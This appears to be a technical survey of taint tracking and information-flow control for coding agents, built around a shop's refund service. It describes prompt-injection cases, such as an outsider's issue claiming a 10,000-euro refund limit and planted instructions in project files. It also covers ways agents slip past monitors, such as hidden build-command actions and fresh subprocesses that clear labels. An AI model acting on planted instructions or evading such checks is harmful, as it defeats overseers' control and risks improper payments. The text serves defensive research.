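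Giving each key its own label avoids the problem, as it did for most of CompGuard's false alarms. But the labels also have to stay separate inside the program. Services often load a settings file into a single variable, and a tracker with one label per variable would merge the labels again. The tracker needs a label for each field within the variable.

Even labeling each field of an object separately may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues did this and still got two false alarms out of five in a test on n8n, a large program for automating workflows. A library had merged several objects into one, which spread the labels on a user's input to unrelated text about the data. Something similar could happen in the shop if the service combined its default settings with those from the file.

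False alarms are harder to avoid when code can fail. Suppose the service writes a log message before each refund, and the logging function fails if it doesn't recognise the message's colour. An agent that misspelled the colour would then prevent every refund, so a tracker that covers errors has to treat the colour as something that can affect payments. It will raise the same alarm when the agent picks a valid colour, unless it can prove that the function won't fail.

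To measure how much trouble this causes, King and colleagues analysed six security-critical pieces of Java code, three for logging in and three for cryptography, with a static tool that follows both explicit and implicit flows. They then checked by hand whether the program could take each path the tool reported.

| Source of the alarm | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows | 17 | 0% |
| Ordinary conditions | 25 | about 30% |
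| Possible errors | 845 | about 85% |

The tool raised 887 alarms, of which 725 were false. Most came from errors that could happen in almost any line of Java, such as using an object that doesn't exist. If such a line runs only after a decision based on a secret, the tool has to flag it, because the program might crash there and reveal the decision.

Still, 145 of the 162 true alarms came from implicit flows, so a tool that ignored them would have missed nearly nine in ten real leaks. King and colleagues counted an alarm as true if the path could occur, however little it revealed, so the number of serious leaks may be smaller. The figures for ordinary conditions are the most relevant to E1, because `amount <= limit` is an ordinary condition. A false-alarm rate of 30 per cent is tolerable for a guard on payments, although 25 alarms is a small sample.

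### Which implicit flows are worth following

A tracker can follow some implicit flows and not others. King and colleagues suggest ranking alarms, with explicit flows first, ordinary conditions next and errors last. They also suggest letting programmers mark code that someone has reviewed. *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015), on software for phones and other devices, also ranks results and drops the lowest-ranked ones. It mentions dynamic trackers that pass labels only through selected conditions.

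Another option is to distinguish the two kinds of influence. *White-Box Analysis over Machine Learning* (2021) does this to predict how settings affect a program's speed. It gives every setting its own label and records separately whether the setting influenced a value or a decision. A team that did the same could require trusted influences on both values and decisions for `pay`, but only on values for a function that writes reports. Tracking decisions slowed the program considerably in that work too, so the researchers did it in a separate run on a smaller workload.

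Which flows the shop needs to track depends on the harm it wants to prevent and on who wrote the code. Tracking explicit flows is enough for code injection, E3 and E4, because the damage comes from the value that reaches the sink. It isn't enough if the program rebuilds that value from constants, as the second version of E2 does, instead of copying or computing it.

For E1, the tracker also has to follow the conditions that determine whether `pay` runs. There are usually few of them, and a backward slice from `pay` will find them, so the shop can leave out the rest of the program. The shop should run this as a static check before accepting the edit. It then gets one alarm showing that `max_refund` controls payments, and someone can approve or reject the new limit before it blocks any refunds.

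Hidden flows matter most when the shop can't trust the code. Balliu and colleagues suggest that observable secrecy may be enough to find mistakes in a trusted programmer's code, but they require noninterference for malicious code, because its author can choose a kind of flow that the tracker misses. E1 to E5 change only data, and the shop's own developers wrote the refund function. But a coding agent that is allowed to change the functions that prepare an order for `refund` could write a skipped assignment like the one in Fenton's example, by accident or on purpose. For those functions, the shop needs an analysis that covers both branches.

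## Can labels follow an agent across files and processes?

A taint tracker relies on the harness's record of what the agent changed, and that record can be incomplete. Suppose the agent writes a script called `tidy.py` and runs it. The harness records the command `python tidy.py`, but if the script raises `max_refund` by writing directly to the file, the harness doesn't record that change.

Tracking an agent through the operating system works better than reading its scripts beforehand, since a script may start other programs or work out file names as it runs. A program on Linux needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Labels kept in the kernel can therefore follow the agent's influence from program to program, whether a tool call or a script started them. Several recent tools do this with eBPF, a Linux feature that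 runs small programs inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs. Developers don't have to change the agent or the kernel's own code.

### Rules for processes, files and networks

A process is a running program. It does most of its work on data in its own memory, without calling the kernel, so the kernel can't trace where each value came from. The kernel therefore keeps one label for the whole process and one for each file.

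Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, describe a Linux monitor for agents whose rules use the same join as taint tracking inside a program. For processes *P* and *Q* and a file *O*, with *S* for the label,

*S*(*Q*) ← *S*(*Q*) ⊔ *S*(*P*) when *P* starts *Q*,

*S*(*O*) ← *S*(*O*) ⊔ *S*(*P*) when *P* opens *O* for writing,

*S*(*P*) ← *S*(*P*) ⊔ *S*(*O*) when *P* opens *O* for reading.

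A process that switches to a different program keeps its label. When a process tries to use the network, the kernel compares its label with the rules and can refuse. Here is E1 under these rules, with A as the label for the agent's influence:

| Step | Event | What now has the label A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop starts the agent | The harness |
| 2 | The harness starts a shell, which runs Python | The harness, the shell and Python |
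| 3 | The script raises the limit in `limits.yaml` | Also the file |
| 4 | The agent finishes and its processes end | Only the file |
| 5 | Two days later, the refund service reads the file | The file and the refund service |
| 6 | The service contacts the payment provider for a refund of 2,500 euros | The kernel can refuse |

The kernel's rules catch E1, which ordinary taint tracking misses. They don't need a program-counter label to do this, because everything the service does after step 5 counts as influenced by the agent. For the same reason, the rules also stop a refund of 60 euros, and E5 produces exactly the same table as E1.

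ContractWarden checks both when a process opens a connection and each time it sends data. A refund service might connect to the payment provider when it starts and read the limit later, so a check on new connections alone would come too early.

Deleting a file is harder to track. If the agent deleted `limits.yaml` and the service fell back on a built-in limit, the service would never read a labelled file. To cover this case, a system also has to label the folder.

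### HiStar and Flume

These rules come from research operating systems of the 2000s. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, built a system whose kernel labels every object, including files, memory and devices. Its central guarantee concerns two objects, *A* and *B*. If *A* is more tainted than *B* in some category, the contents of *A* can affect *B* only if a thread that owns the category takes part. (A thread is a single sequence of instructions within a process.)

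The main example for HiStar is a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. A 110-line program starts the scanner and is the only program allowed to pass on the scanner's results, so the secrecy of the user's files depends on those 110 lines. After a restart, HiStar restores the whole system, including the labels, from a copy on disk.

Flume brought similar controls to Linux and OpenBSD. In Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, each process *p* has a set of integrity tags, *I*ₚ, and each tag certifies that all of the process's inputs meet some standard. Without special privileges, *p* may send data to *q* only if

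*I*_q ⊆ *I*ₚ,

so the sender needs every tag that the receiver has. Files and folders follow the same rule. In one example, an administrator wants to edit a script that runs with full privileges when the machine starts. Flume runs the editor with a "vendor-certified" tag, and the editor can then read only files with that tag. This includes its configuration files, so an altered setting can't corrupt the edit.

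The shop could create a tag for data the finance department has approved and give it to the refund service, `limits.yaml` and the folder that holds the file. An agent without the tag couldn't write to the file, delete it or replace it, so Flume would stop E1 at the write, two days before any payment. It would also stop E5, because the log colour is in the same file.

Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on a wiki with 91,000 lines of code, of which they had to change about a thousand. The wiki ran 43 per cent slower when serving pages and 34 per cent slower when saving them. They attribute most of the slowdown to running the monitor outside the kernel.

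### ActPlane

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, apply these ideas to coding agents. They first studied the instruction files that tell agents how to behave in 64 popular software projects. Of 2,116 statements in those files, 64 per cent were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on an action. The policies differed in what a guard would need to check:

| What the check needs | Share of policies |
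|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning or style | 17% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| One event, such as a command or a file access | 29% |
| Several events | 16% |

A policy that depends on several events might require the agent to run the tests before committing a change, or bar data in an environment file from reaching the network. Such policies are a small share of the total, but 81 per cent of the projects had at least one. Most of these policies concern the order of steps. Of the 607 policies that ActPlane could enforce, only 95 needed a label that starts from a file, which is the kind of tracking the shop needs.

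#### The rule language

An ActPlane rule specifies where a label starts, which operation it affects and what the kernel should do. It also gives a reason, which the harness passes on to the agent. A rule for the shop might look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "coding-agent"
rule no-agent-influence-on-payments:
    block connect endpoint "payments.example" if AGENT
    because "This process has read data that an agent changed."
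```

`block` prevents an operation, `kill` ends the process after the operation, and `notify` only sends a message. A rule can also depend on earlier events. For example, it can allow a commit only if the tests have passed since the last code change.

An agent can add rules for itself and the processes it starts, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it began. Zheng and colleagues let agents write rules because most policies don't give the exact commands and paths, which the agent can find in the project. A Codex agent translated all 607 enforceable policies into valid rules, at about three cents each.

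The kernel stores the labels of each process, file and network address as a row of 64 bits, one for each possible label. It passes labels on by combining two rows with a single "or" operation, which only adds labels.

#### The test on 190 traces

To test ActPlane, the researchers chose 38 rules from their study and had an agent generate five traces for each. A trace is a record of realistic coding work up to a decision. Two of the five complied with the rule and three broke it. The violations came in three forms:

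- a direct tool call
- a script that the agent had written earlier
- an action hidden inside something that looked harmless, such as a build command

Each trace ran under five guards. A tested agent then continued for up to five steps, and a language model judged whether the guard had intervened correctly and whether the agent then tried to comply.

| Guard | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly interrupted, of 76 |
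|---|---|---|
| A language model that checks each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Patterns in tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of the violations, while the three tool-call guards detected 34 to 40 per cent. All the guards did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call guards detected almost none of the hidden ones.

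Without explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations, but the agent complied after only 31.4 per cent of detections, compared with 97.7 per cent when it received a reason. Nearly all the full system's false alarms came from rules that were too broad. When the translating agent could revise its rules once after seeing the missed cases, detection rose to 94.7 per cent.

This is good evidence that a guard should work below the tool interface, but weaker evidence that labels catch altered values. Two thirds of the violations were in a script or hidden, because Zheng and colleagues designed the test to examine that gap. Most of ActPlane's advantage therefore concerns hidden calls, as does much of the CompGuard study. No trace in the paper follows an altered setting into a separate service that later misuses it.

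In a second test, ActPlane enforced rules written from the descriptions of 361 workplace tasks. It stopped 78 of the 106 cases in which the agent had behaved unsafely without it, but also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe. Some of the 28 missed cases were changes to a database inside a service container, a packaged program with its own isolated environment. The rules covered these changes, but ActPlane had no hook on the path they took. E3 and E4 could escape enforcement in the same way.

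ActPlane raised the score for meeting the user's request by 9.9 points on 21 coding tasks, so the guard didn't seem to hinder useful work.

#### Cost and limits

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9 per cent and a Linux kernel build by 6.5 per cent. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4 per cent. No rule took effect in any of these runs.

Cui and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown when they compared ActPlane with ContractWarden on programs that do little but open, read and close files. ActPlane slowed these programs by 33 to 61 per cent in a virtual machine and by 137 to 179 per cent on a physical one. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model, so the lower figures are a better guide for a coding session. A busy refund service could be closer to the higher ones. ActPlane also passed only 9 of 19 security tests, partly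 because it lacked a check when a process sends data. Cui and colleagues caution that they derived the tests from ContractWarden's own aims and ran each on ActPlane only once.

ActPlane doesn't examine file contents, so it can't distinguish a new refund limit from a new log colour. Its rules also apply only to the agent and the processes it starts, so the shop would have to put the refund service under the same rules before the service could trigger one.

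The third limit concerns over-tainting. Zheng and colleagues suggest reducing it by starting a fresh subprocess, which clears the inherited labels. An agent that could do this freely could remove its label and then edit `limits.yaml`. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that nobody can remove safety labels set by a higher authority.

### Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe

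Two other tools from 2026 record the agent's influence without blocking anything. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single mark that means "connected to the agent". The mark spreads through new processes and through successful reads and writes, and it stays on a renamed file. This is useful because many programs save a file by writing a new copy and giving it the old name. When a marked process ends, its parent also receives the mark, so short-lived helper programs stay connected to the rest of the agent's work.

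*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records more about the cause of a change than which agent made it. The tool intercepts the agent's messages to the language model just before encryption and gives each new prompt its own label, which then passes to processes, files and network connections. If a payment turned out to be wrong, the shop could trace it back to the prompt that led to the edit.

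| | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| What the label identifies | The agent | One prompt |
| What carries it | Processes and ordinary files | Processes, files and network connections |
| Limits on its spread | None once a process or file has the mark | A fresh label for each prompt, and blocks on older labels and labels from other sessions |
| Test of accuracy | One scripted scenario, correct in all 30 runs of each version on two kinds of machine | Two case studies |
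| Slowdown | 0.2% to 3.5% | 4.5% to 8.0% |

Labels often spread too widely. If an agent reads one labelled file at the start of a session, everything it does afterwards could inherit that label. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label at the next prompt and recording a link to the old one. It also records the transfers it blocks, so an investigator can still follow the connection. Users can make labels expire, but this is risky for settings. If labels expired after one week and a customer first asked for a large refund after two weeks, the link to E1 would be gone.

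Neither test measures how often the labels are wrong. Agent-Warden gave the known correct answer in all 30 runs of its scenario, but those runs don't show how many unrelated processes it would mark on a busy machine. Bao and colleagues state that they haven't yet measured AgentLoupe's false alarms or missed links.

AgentLoupe's case studies cover delayed effects. In one, the agent installed a scheduled job, and the system's scheduler ran it an hour later, outside the agent's family of processes. In the other, an agent wrote an instruction into a project file, and an agent in a later session obeyed it. Bao and colleagues traced both back to the prompt that started them.

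### The five edits under operating-system labels

Applying the published rules to the refund service gives these results, assuming that the refund service itself is on a machine with the monitor:

| Edit | ActPlane | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Can block the payment | Records the path | Records the path and the prompt |
| E2, through a file on the same machine | Can block the payment | Records the path | Records the path and the prompt |
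| E2, on another machine | Loses the label | Loses the mark | Loses the label |
| E3 and E4, through a database server | Probably misses them | Misses them | May record them, with a label on the whole server |
| E5 | Treats it like E1 | Treats it like E1 | Treats it like E1 |

For E2, the kernel has no separate label for an environment variable, but it doesn't need one if the value comes from a file. The program that starts the service takes on the file's label when it reads the file, and the service inherits that label along with the variable. If the agent starts the service, the service inherits the label directly from the agent. Shah and Kathrotia's CompGuard avoids part of the problem because its kernel layer runs each of the agent's turns in a fresh process with a cleaned environment.

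E3 and E4 are difficult because the agent changes the orders table indirectly, by sending a command to the database server. Agent-Warden doesn't follow network connections or local channels between programs, so its tracking stops there. AgentLoupe can pass the label to the server, but the kernel can't distinguish individual orders inside it, so one changed account number could mark every order the server handles.

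None of the three exempts E5, and moving the log colour to its own file wouldn't help. The refund service reads both files, so it would still pick up the agent's label before making a payment. To avoid this, the shop would have to move logging into a separate process that sends nothing back to the service. Finer labels are possible if the operating system also controls how programs handle values. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for private data on a modified version of Android, but it tracks secrecy and not integrity.

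#### After the session, or on another machine

Labels kept by the kernel survive the end of a session more easily than labels kept by tools inside the harness. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives a test case in which FIDES therefore loses the source of a report written in a later session. In Agent-Warden's scenario, a marked file still had its mark when an independent program read it tens of seconds after the agent had finished.

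But Agent-Warden's marks exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards its record of the file. E1 would then look like any other setting. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks on disk with the files, which would be somewhat slower.

Labels are harder to keep when data moves between machines. An agent could set `PAYMENTS_MODE` through a hosting company's control panel, and the new value would reach the service without a label. The label is also lost if the agent edits `limits.yaml` on a developer's computer and the live server fetches the file through Git. *Decentralized Information Flow Control on a Cluster* (Cliffer, 2007) extends Flume to track data between computers, but this depends on the system software of every machine involved, and a shop rarely controls its hosting company's software. The shop could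 still block the agent's connection to the control panel, or use the Git history to label files again when they arrive.

Flume's integrity tags are safer than ActPlane's labels when a label gets lost. ActPlane marks what the agent has touched, so losing a label makes the agent's data look harmless. Flume instead marks what someone has approved. If the approval tag on `limits.yaml` got lost, the service would refuse to read the file and refunds would stop. For payments, that is better than trusting the agent's data by mistake. However, the service would need a special privilege to accept customers' requests from the network, because Flume gives everything from outside an empty set of tags.

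#### Checking only at the boundary

Another option is to treat everything the agent runs as one unit instead of tracking individual processes. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in a virtual machine and checks each file change and network request that leaves it against a policy. If the policy doesn't settle a case, the monitor holds the change while the agent continues on a private copy. A language model or a person then decides whether to allow it, using a record of what the agent did next. On AgentDojo, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

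The delay helps if the harm appears while the agent is still working, for example when a newly installed Git hook tries to send out a key. It would help less with E1, where the harm usually comes after the agent has finished, so the reviewer would have to recognise from the edit alone that 10,000 euros is too high.

A monitor at the boundary also can't see how the agent turns what it reads into what it writes. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent following planted instructions doesn't deliberately disguise the values it passes on. If the agent does disguise them, the monitor can still hold back every change, but its record of where the values came from is no longer reliable.

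## Do labels survive a language model that rewrites what it reads?

An operating system can record that an agent read a customer's message and later changed `limits.yaml`, but not whether the message influenced the change, because any such influence happens inside the language model. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from line to line. In a language model, any part of the output may depend on any part of the context, which is all the text the model has received in the session.

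The only safe rule is to give each output the join of all the labels in the context:

ℓ(output) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*mₙ*),

where *m*₁ to *mₙ* are the messages, tool results and tool descriptions that the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through a language model an open problem. It warns of "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

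The shop could avoid the problem by treating everything the agent writes as untrusted, but then a person would have to approve every edit that affects payments. Finer labels help if the shop only wants to catch edits that an outsider may have influenced.

### One issue report and a settings file

Suppose an employee tells the agent to deal with issue 42 in the shop's public bug tracker. In the issue, an outsider asks for yellow log messages and adds that the finance department has agreed to a refund limit of 10,000 euros.

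| Step | What the agent does | Context afterwards | Label on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the employee's request | T | |
| 2 | Reads `limits.yaml` | T | |
| 3 | Reads issue 42 | U | |
| 4 | Changes the log colour | U | U |
| 5 | Raises `max_refund` | U | U |
| 6 | Corrects a spelling mistake in a comment | U | U |

The agent saw the spelling mistake at step 2, before it read the issue. Its correction still gets the label U because nobody can show from the output that the issue didn't influence it.

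Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar session with an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The developer marks the file-writing tool as closed to untrusted input. Once the agent has read an outsider's issue, the software blocks any write or asks a person to approve it. Microsoft lists as a limitation that the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the issue from the context.

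Reading trusted material afterwards doesn't change the label back to T, because T ⊔ U = U. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that a label made up of *n* possible readers and *k* levels of trust can become stricter at most *n* + *k* − 1 times in a session. With only T and U, the label can become stricter only once, and reading issue 42 is enough to cause that change.

A coding agent is likely to reach this point early. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) counts a project's README, its instruction file for agents, its stored prompts, the comments in its source code and the output of shell commands as untrusted. An agent often reads several of these before its first edit.

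The usefulness of labels also depends heavily on how sources are labelled. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an extension to the server that connects agents to GitHub. The extension labels files and issues from public repositories untrusted and those from private repositories trusted. An agent working on an open-source project therefore has an untrusted context as soon as it opens the code. In a private repository, the extension can label text as trusted when it shouldn't, for example when an employee pastes a customer's complaint into an issue.

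### One model plans and another reads

The main solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model, the planner, chooses which tools to call and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but can't call tools. Its answers go into variables, which the planner can refer to by name without seeing their contents. An ordinary program fills in the values when a tool runs. A planted instruction can still corrupt a value, but it can't reach the planner.

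CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends this pattern with labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it.
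3. If the program has to make sense of untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and stores the answer in a variable.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call.

If the employee asks for "the log colour that issue 42 wants", the plan might be:

```
report = read_issue(42)
colour = ask_reader("Which log colour does this request?", report)
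write_setting("log_colour", colour)
```

The plan names the setting before anyone reads the issue, so the outsider can choose the colour but can't make the edit change `max_refund` instead. A policy could let `log_colour` take values from any source and require values for `max_refund` to come from the finance department. CaMeL would then allow E5, and would block E1 if the new limit came from the issue. A single label on the whole context can't separate the two edits in this way. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, a recipient's address likewise stays untrusted because the quarantined model took it from an email.

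But CaMeL can't plan for "deal with issue 42", because the steps depend on the text of the issue, which the planner doesn't see. Its protection also depends on the policies. *SPA* points out that someone has to write these for each tool, and that a wrong or incomplete policy weakens the guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as exceptions and reflection make the plans hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language with bounded loops.

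*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, however, cite losses in task completion of up to 30 per cent for CaMeL and FIDES.

### FIDES lets the planner look

FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables, but its planner works step by step and can change course as results arrive. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* sets out the procedure:

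1. A tool returns its result with a label on each field.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the context's label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The context keeps its label.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or inspect it. Inspecting it adds the variable's label to the context.
4. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the label on the decision to make the call and the label on each argument.

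The planner can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer, for example to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. FIDES adds this form to the label. The order is

boolean ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text,

because a boolean carries only one bit, while free text can carry a whole instruction. For issue 42, the planner could ask whether the issue concerns the log colour, the refund limit or something else. After it inspects the answer, its context contains untrusted data, but only a choice of three. The shop's policy can accept that for some tools and reject it for others.

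The researchers tested FIDES on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. An agent without protection carried out 152 planted instructions. FIDES with its policy checks turned off carried out 21, and with the checks on it carried out none. A simple agent with the same checks and no hidden variables also carried out none, but completed fewer tasks in three of the four areas:

| Tasks completed, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
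|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse in travel because many of the tools there accept untrusted contexts anyway, and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, its travel score rose from 41 to 68 per cent. In banking, many failures came from tasks that required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES blocks on purpose. A request to "deal with issue 42" is very similar to these tasks.

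The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the finding of zero successful attacks shows that the checks work when the labels are right. They did not measure how often developers would label real data correctly.

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, it hides untrusted results from the main model. But if a tool has no label, FIDES treats its results as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets one label leaves a gap without any warning. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

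### Keeping labels for the next session

An agent can also store a planted value and act on it later. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice. The agent follows the request exactly and pays the attacker.

SPA stores each result as an artefact with a value, a label and a description. In later sessions, the planner sees only the description, which identifies the kind of data the artefact holds and the request that produced it. If the plan uses the artefact, SPA restores the label along with the value. If on Monday an agent saved the outsider's claim about a 10,000-euro limit, and on Tuesday an employee asked it to apply "the limit from yesterday", the number would still be labelled untrusted.

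SPA calls the planner once per request. The planner writes a plan using six kinds of step, and a checker examines every path through it before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, SPA stops without returning the reason to the planner, so nobody can use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

The checker also uses a program-counter label to track influence through decisions. If a plan sets the limit to 10,000 only when the issue is urgent, the checker rejects the change even though the number comes from the employee's request. Variables set inside a branch don't exist outside it, so a plan can't contain the skipped assignment that defeats CaMeL's labels.

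The tests used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo and on a version that spreads each task over several requests:

| Test | Flow checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request test, planning before reading stopped all but 4 of the 949 attacks. The flow checks stopped those 4 but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half, mostly because useful work needed untrusted data in a tool that required trusted input. That is a poor tradeoff on this test, but the attacks mostly tried to give the agent new instructions. The paper acknowledges that these attacks barely tested values that do harm in a later session, which the stored labels are meant to address.

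### Helping a blocked agent continue

A refusal is safe, but it can leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to report what would make the blocked call permissible. There are several possibilities:

- An authorised person or program approves this exact call, and the approval can't be used again.
- A registered program cleans or checks the data.
- The agent first completes a required step.
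- The agent does the risky reading in a separate branch.

A branch is a temporary copy of the session that starts with the parent's label. Before the branch runs, the parent sets the format of the answer, such as a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The branch reads the issue, returns these fields and is then discarded, along with everything else it read. The parent's context stays trusted if the organization has decided in advance to trust answers in that format.

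APPA checks that the severity is one of the allowed levels, but an outsider may still have influenced which level the branch returned. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that checking the form of an answer doesn't make it true. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo anything it did outside the session, such as writing a file.

The evaluators compared APPA with two FIDES configurations that they had set up themselves, using three current models. On one test, Bench-Corp, which has 20 multi-step office workflows, APPA completed 87 to 91 per cent of the runs and no attack succeeded. The FIDES configurations completed 36 to 46 per cent, and 26 to 35 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Those configurations had no rules about exact recipients, the order of steps or actions that may happen only once, so much of the difference comes from the policies and is weak evidence about the labels.

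Comparing APPA with reduced versions of itself is more informative. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the suggested remedies lowered completion on Bench-Corp to 35.0 per cent, and removing branches lowered it to 56.5 per cent. No attack succeeded in either case. These recovery features therefore made the agent more useful without weakening the protection.

Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because frontier models now resist its planted instructions without any defence, so a low attack rate there is weak evidence that a label system works.

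### How often a person must approve

Comparisons of task completion can be unfair to label systems. These comparisons usually count a blocked action as a failure, while the unprotected agent acts without the approvals it would often need in practice. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how much an agent can do without asking for approval.

For each task *i*, let *vᵢ* be the number of actions that break the policy and so need approval. The task completion rate with at most *k* approvals is

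TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *vᵢ* ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks).

TCR@0 counts only the tasks that the agent finishes alone. The second measure is the total number of approvals over all completed tasks. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Completed without approval | Approvals in total |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| One label for the whole context | 35.5% | 32.4 |
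| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Kolluri and colleagues built their agent, Prudentia, on FIDES. The planner receives the labels and policies, and must justify looking inside a variable before doing so. It can also prompt a person to endorse the contents, which makes them trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals in total and FIDES needed 36.8, while both completed a similar share of tasks.

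People may also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, since those who see constant prompts tend to approve them without reading. But each endorsement covers more. If an employee endorses issue 42 because of the log colour, the claim about the refund limit becomes trusted too, and the agent can raise the limit without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person makes the right decision and leave the design of the approval screen to later work.

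### Labels based on estimated influence

Another approach is to relax the rule that every output depends on everything in the context. If issue 42 did not influence the spelling correction at step 6, a system could try to establish this and label the correction T.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from only those messages. The new answer can have a less strict label because the model generates it without seeing the other messages. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that the new answer is comparable to the original in usefulness. However, the choice of messages depends on the full context, so untrusted text could still influence which messages the system leaves out.

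Another system, RTBAS, estimates influence either from the model's attention, meaning how strongly it weighs each part of its input, or by asking a language model to judge. *GIF* (2026) measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. In one example, an address had no effect on the output, and *GIF* scored it zero, while the attention method gave it 9 per cent.

The proof in *GIF* covers only small changes to the text the model read, but an attacker can replace the whole text. The strict rule holds whatever the attacker writes. An estimate lacks that guarantee, and an attacker who knows the method could look for text that changes the agent's behaviour but gets a low score.

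The amount of influence is also a poor measure of harm. In E2, the choice between test and live mode is a single bit, so a system that ignored small flows could miss the part of an issue that led the agent to change `PAYMENTS_MODE`.

Estimates are more useful for investigating past events. NeuroTaint, the tool in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines records of an agent's work afterwards and looks for both copied content and influence on decisions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. The shop could use such a tool to decide which of the agent's edits to review first, while still treating all of them as untrusted.

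### Evidence from code edits

Most of these results come from email, banking, travel and office tools. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark that includes a simulated version of the code-hosting site GitLab, but its ordinary tasks are only to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia needed no approvals for these tasks because it could do them without reading any untrusted text.

Fixing a bug is different, because the agent has to find out what is wrong before it knows what to change. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains that a coding agent inspects files, runs commands, sees them fail and changes its approach, so a plan written at the start suits this work badly. Hidden variables don't solve the problem, because a planner that can't read the bug report has to guess which bug to fix, possibly among thousands of files (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025, *Preventing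 Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*).

The quarantined model can pass on a few details, such as the file, the line number and the type of bug, but only as numbers, booleans or choices from a fixed list, because none of these can hold an instruction. In three case studies, including one of a bug-fixing agent, this restriction reduced successful prompt injections to zero.

The method doesn't cover false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of an attack. This is a serious omission for the refund service. The new value in E1 is a number, and E2, E3 and E5 each need only a choice from a short list. The account number in E4 would also pass if it consists of digits. An outsider could therefore use the permitted types to influence all five edits without sending any instructions.

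The best evidence on realistic code work comes from Hu and colleagues, who split the work between two agents. One agent reads the bug report and sends short hints to the other, which sees the repository and the hints but not the report, and makes the changes. They tested this design on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and planted instructions in some of the reports. They report that the design blocks the attacks and still fixes many bugs.

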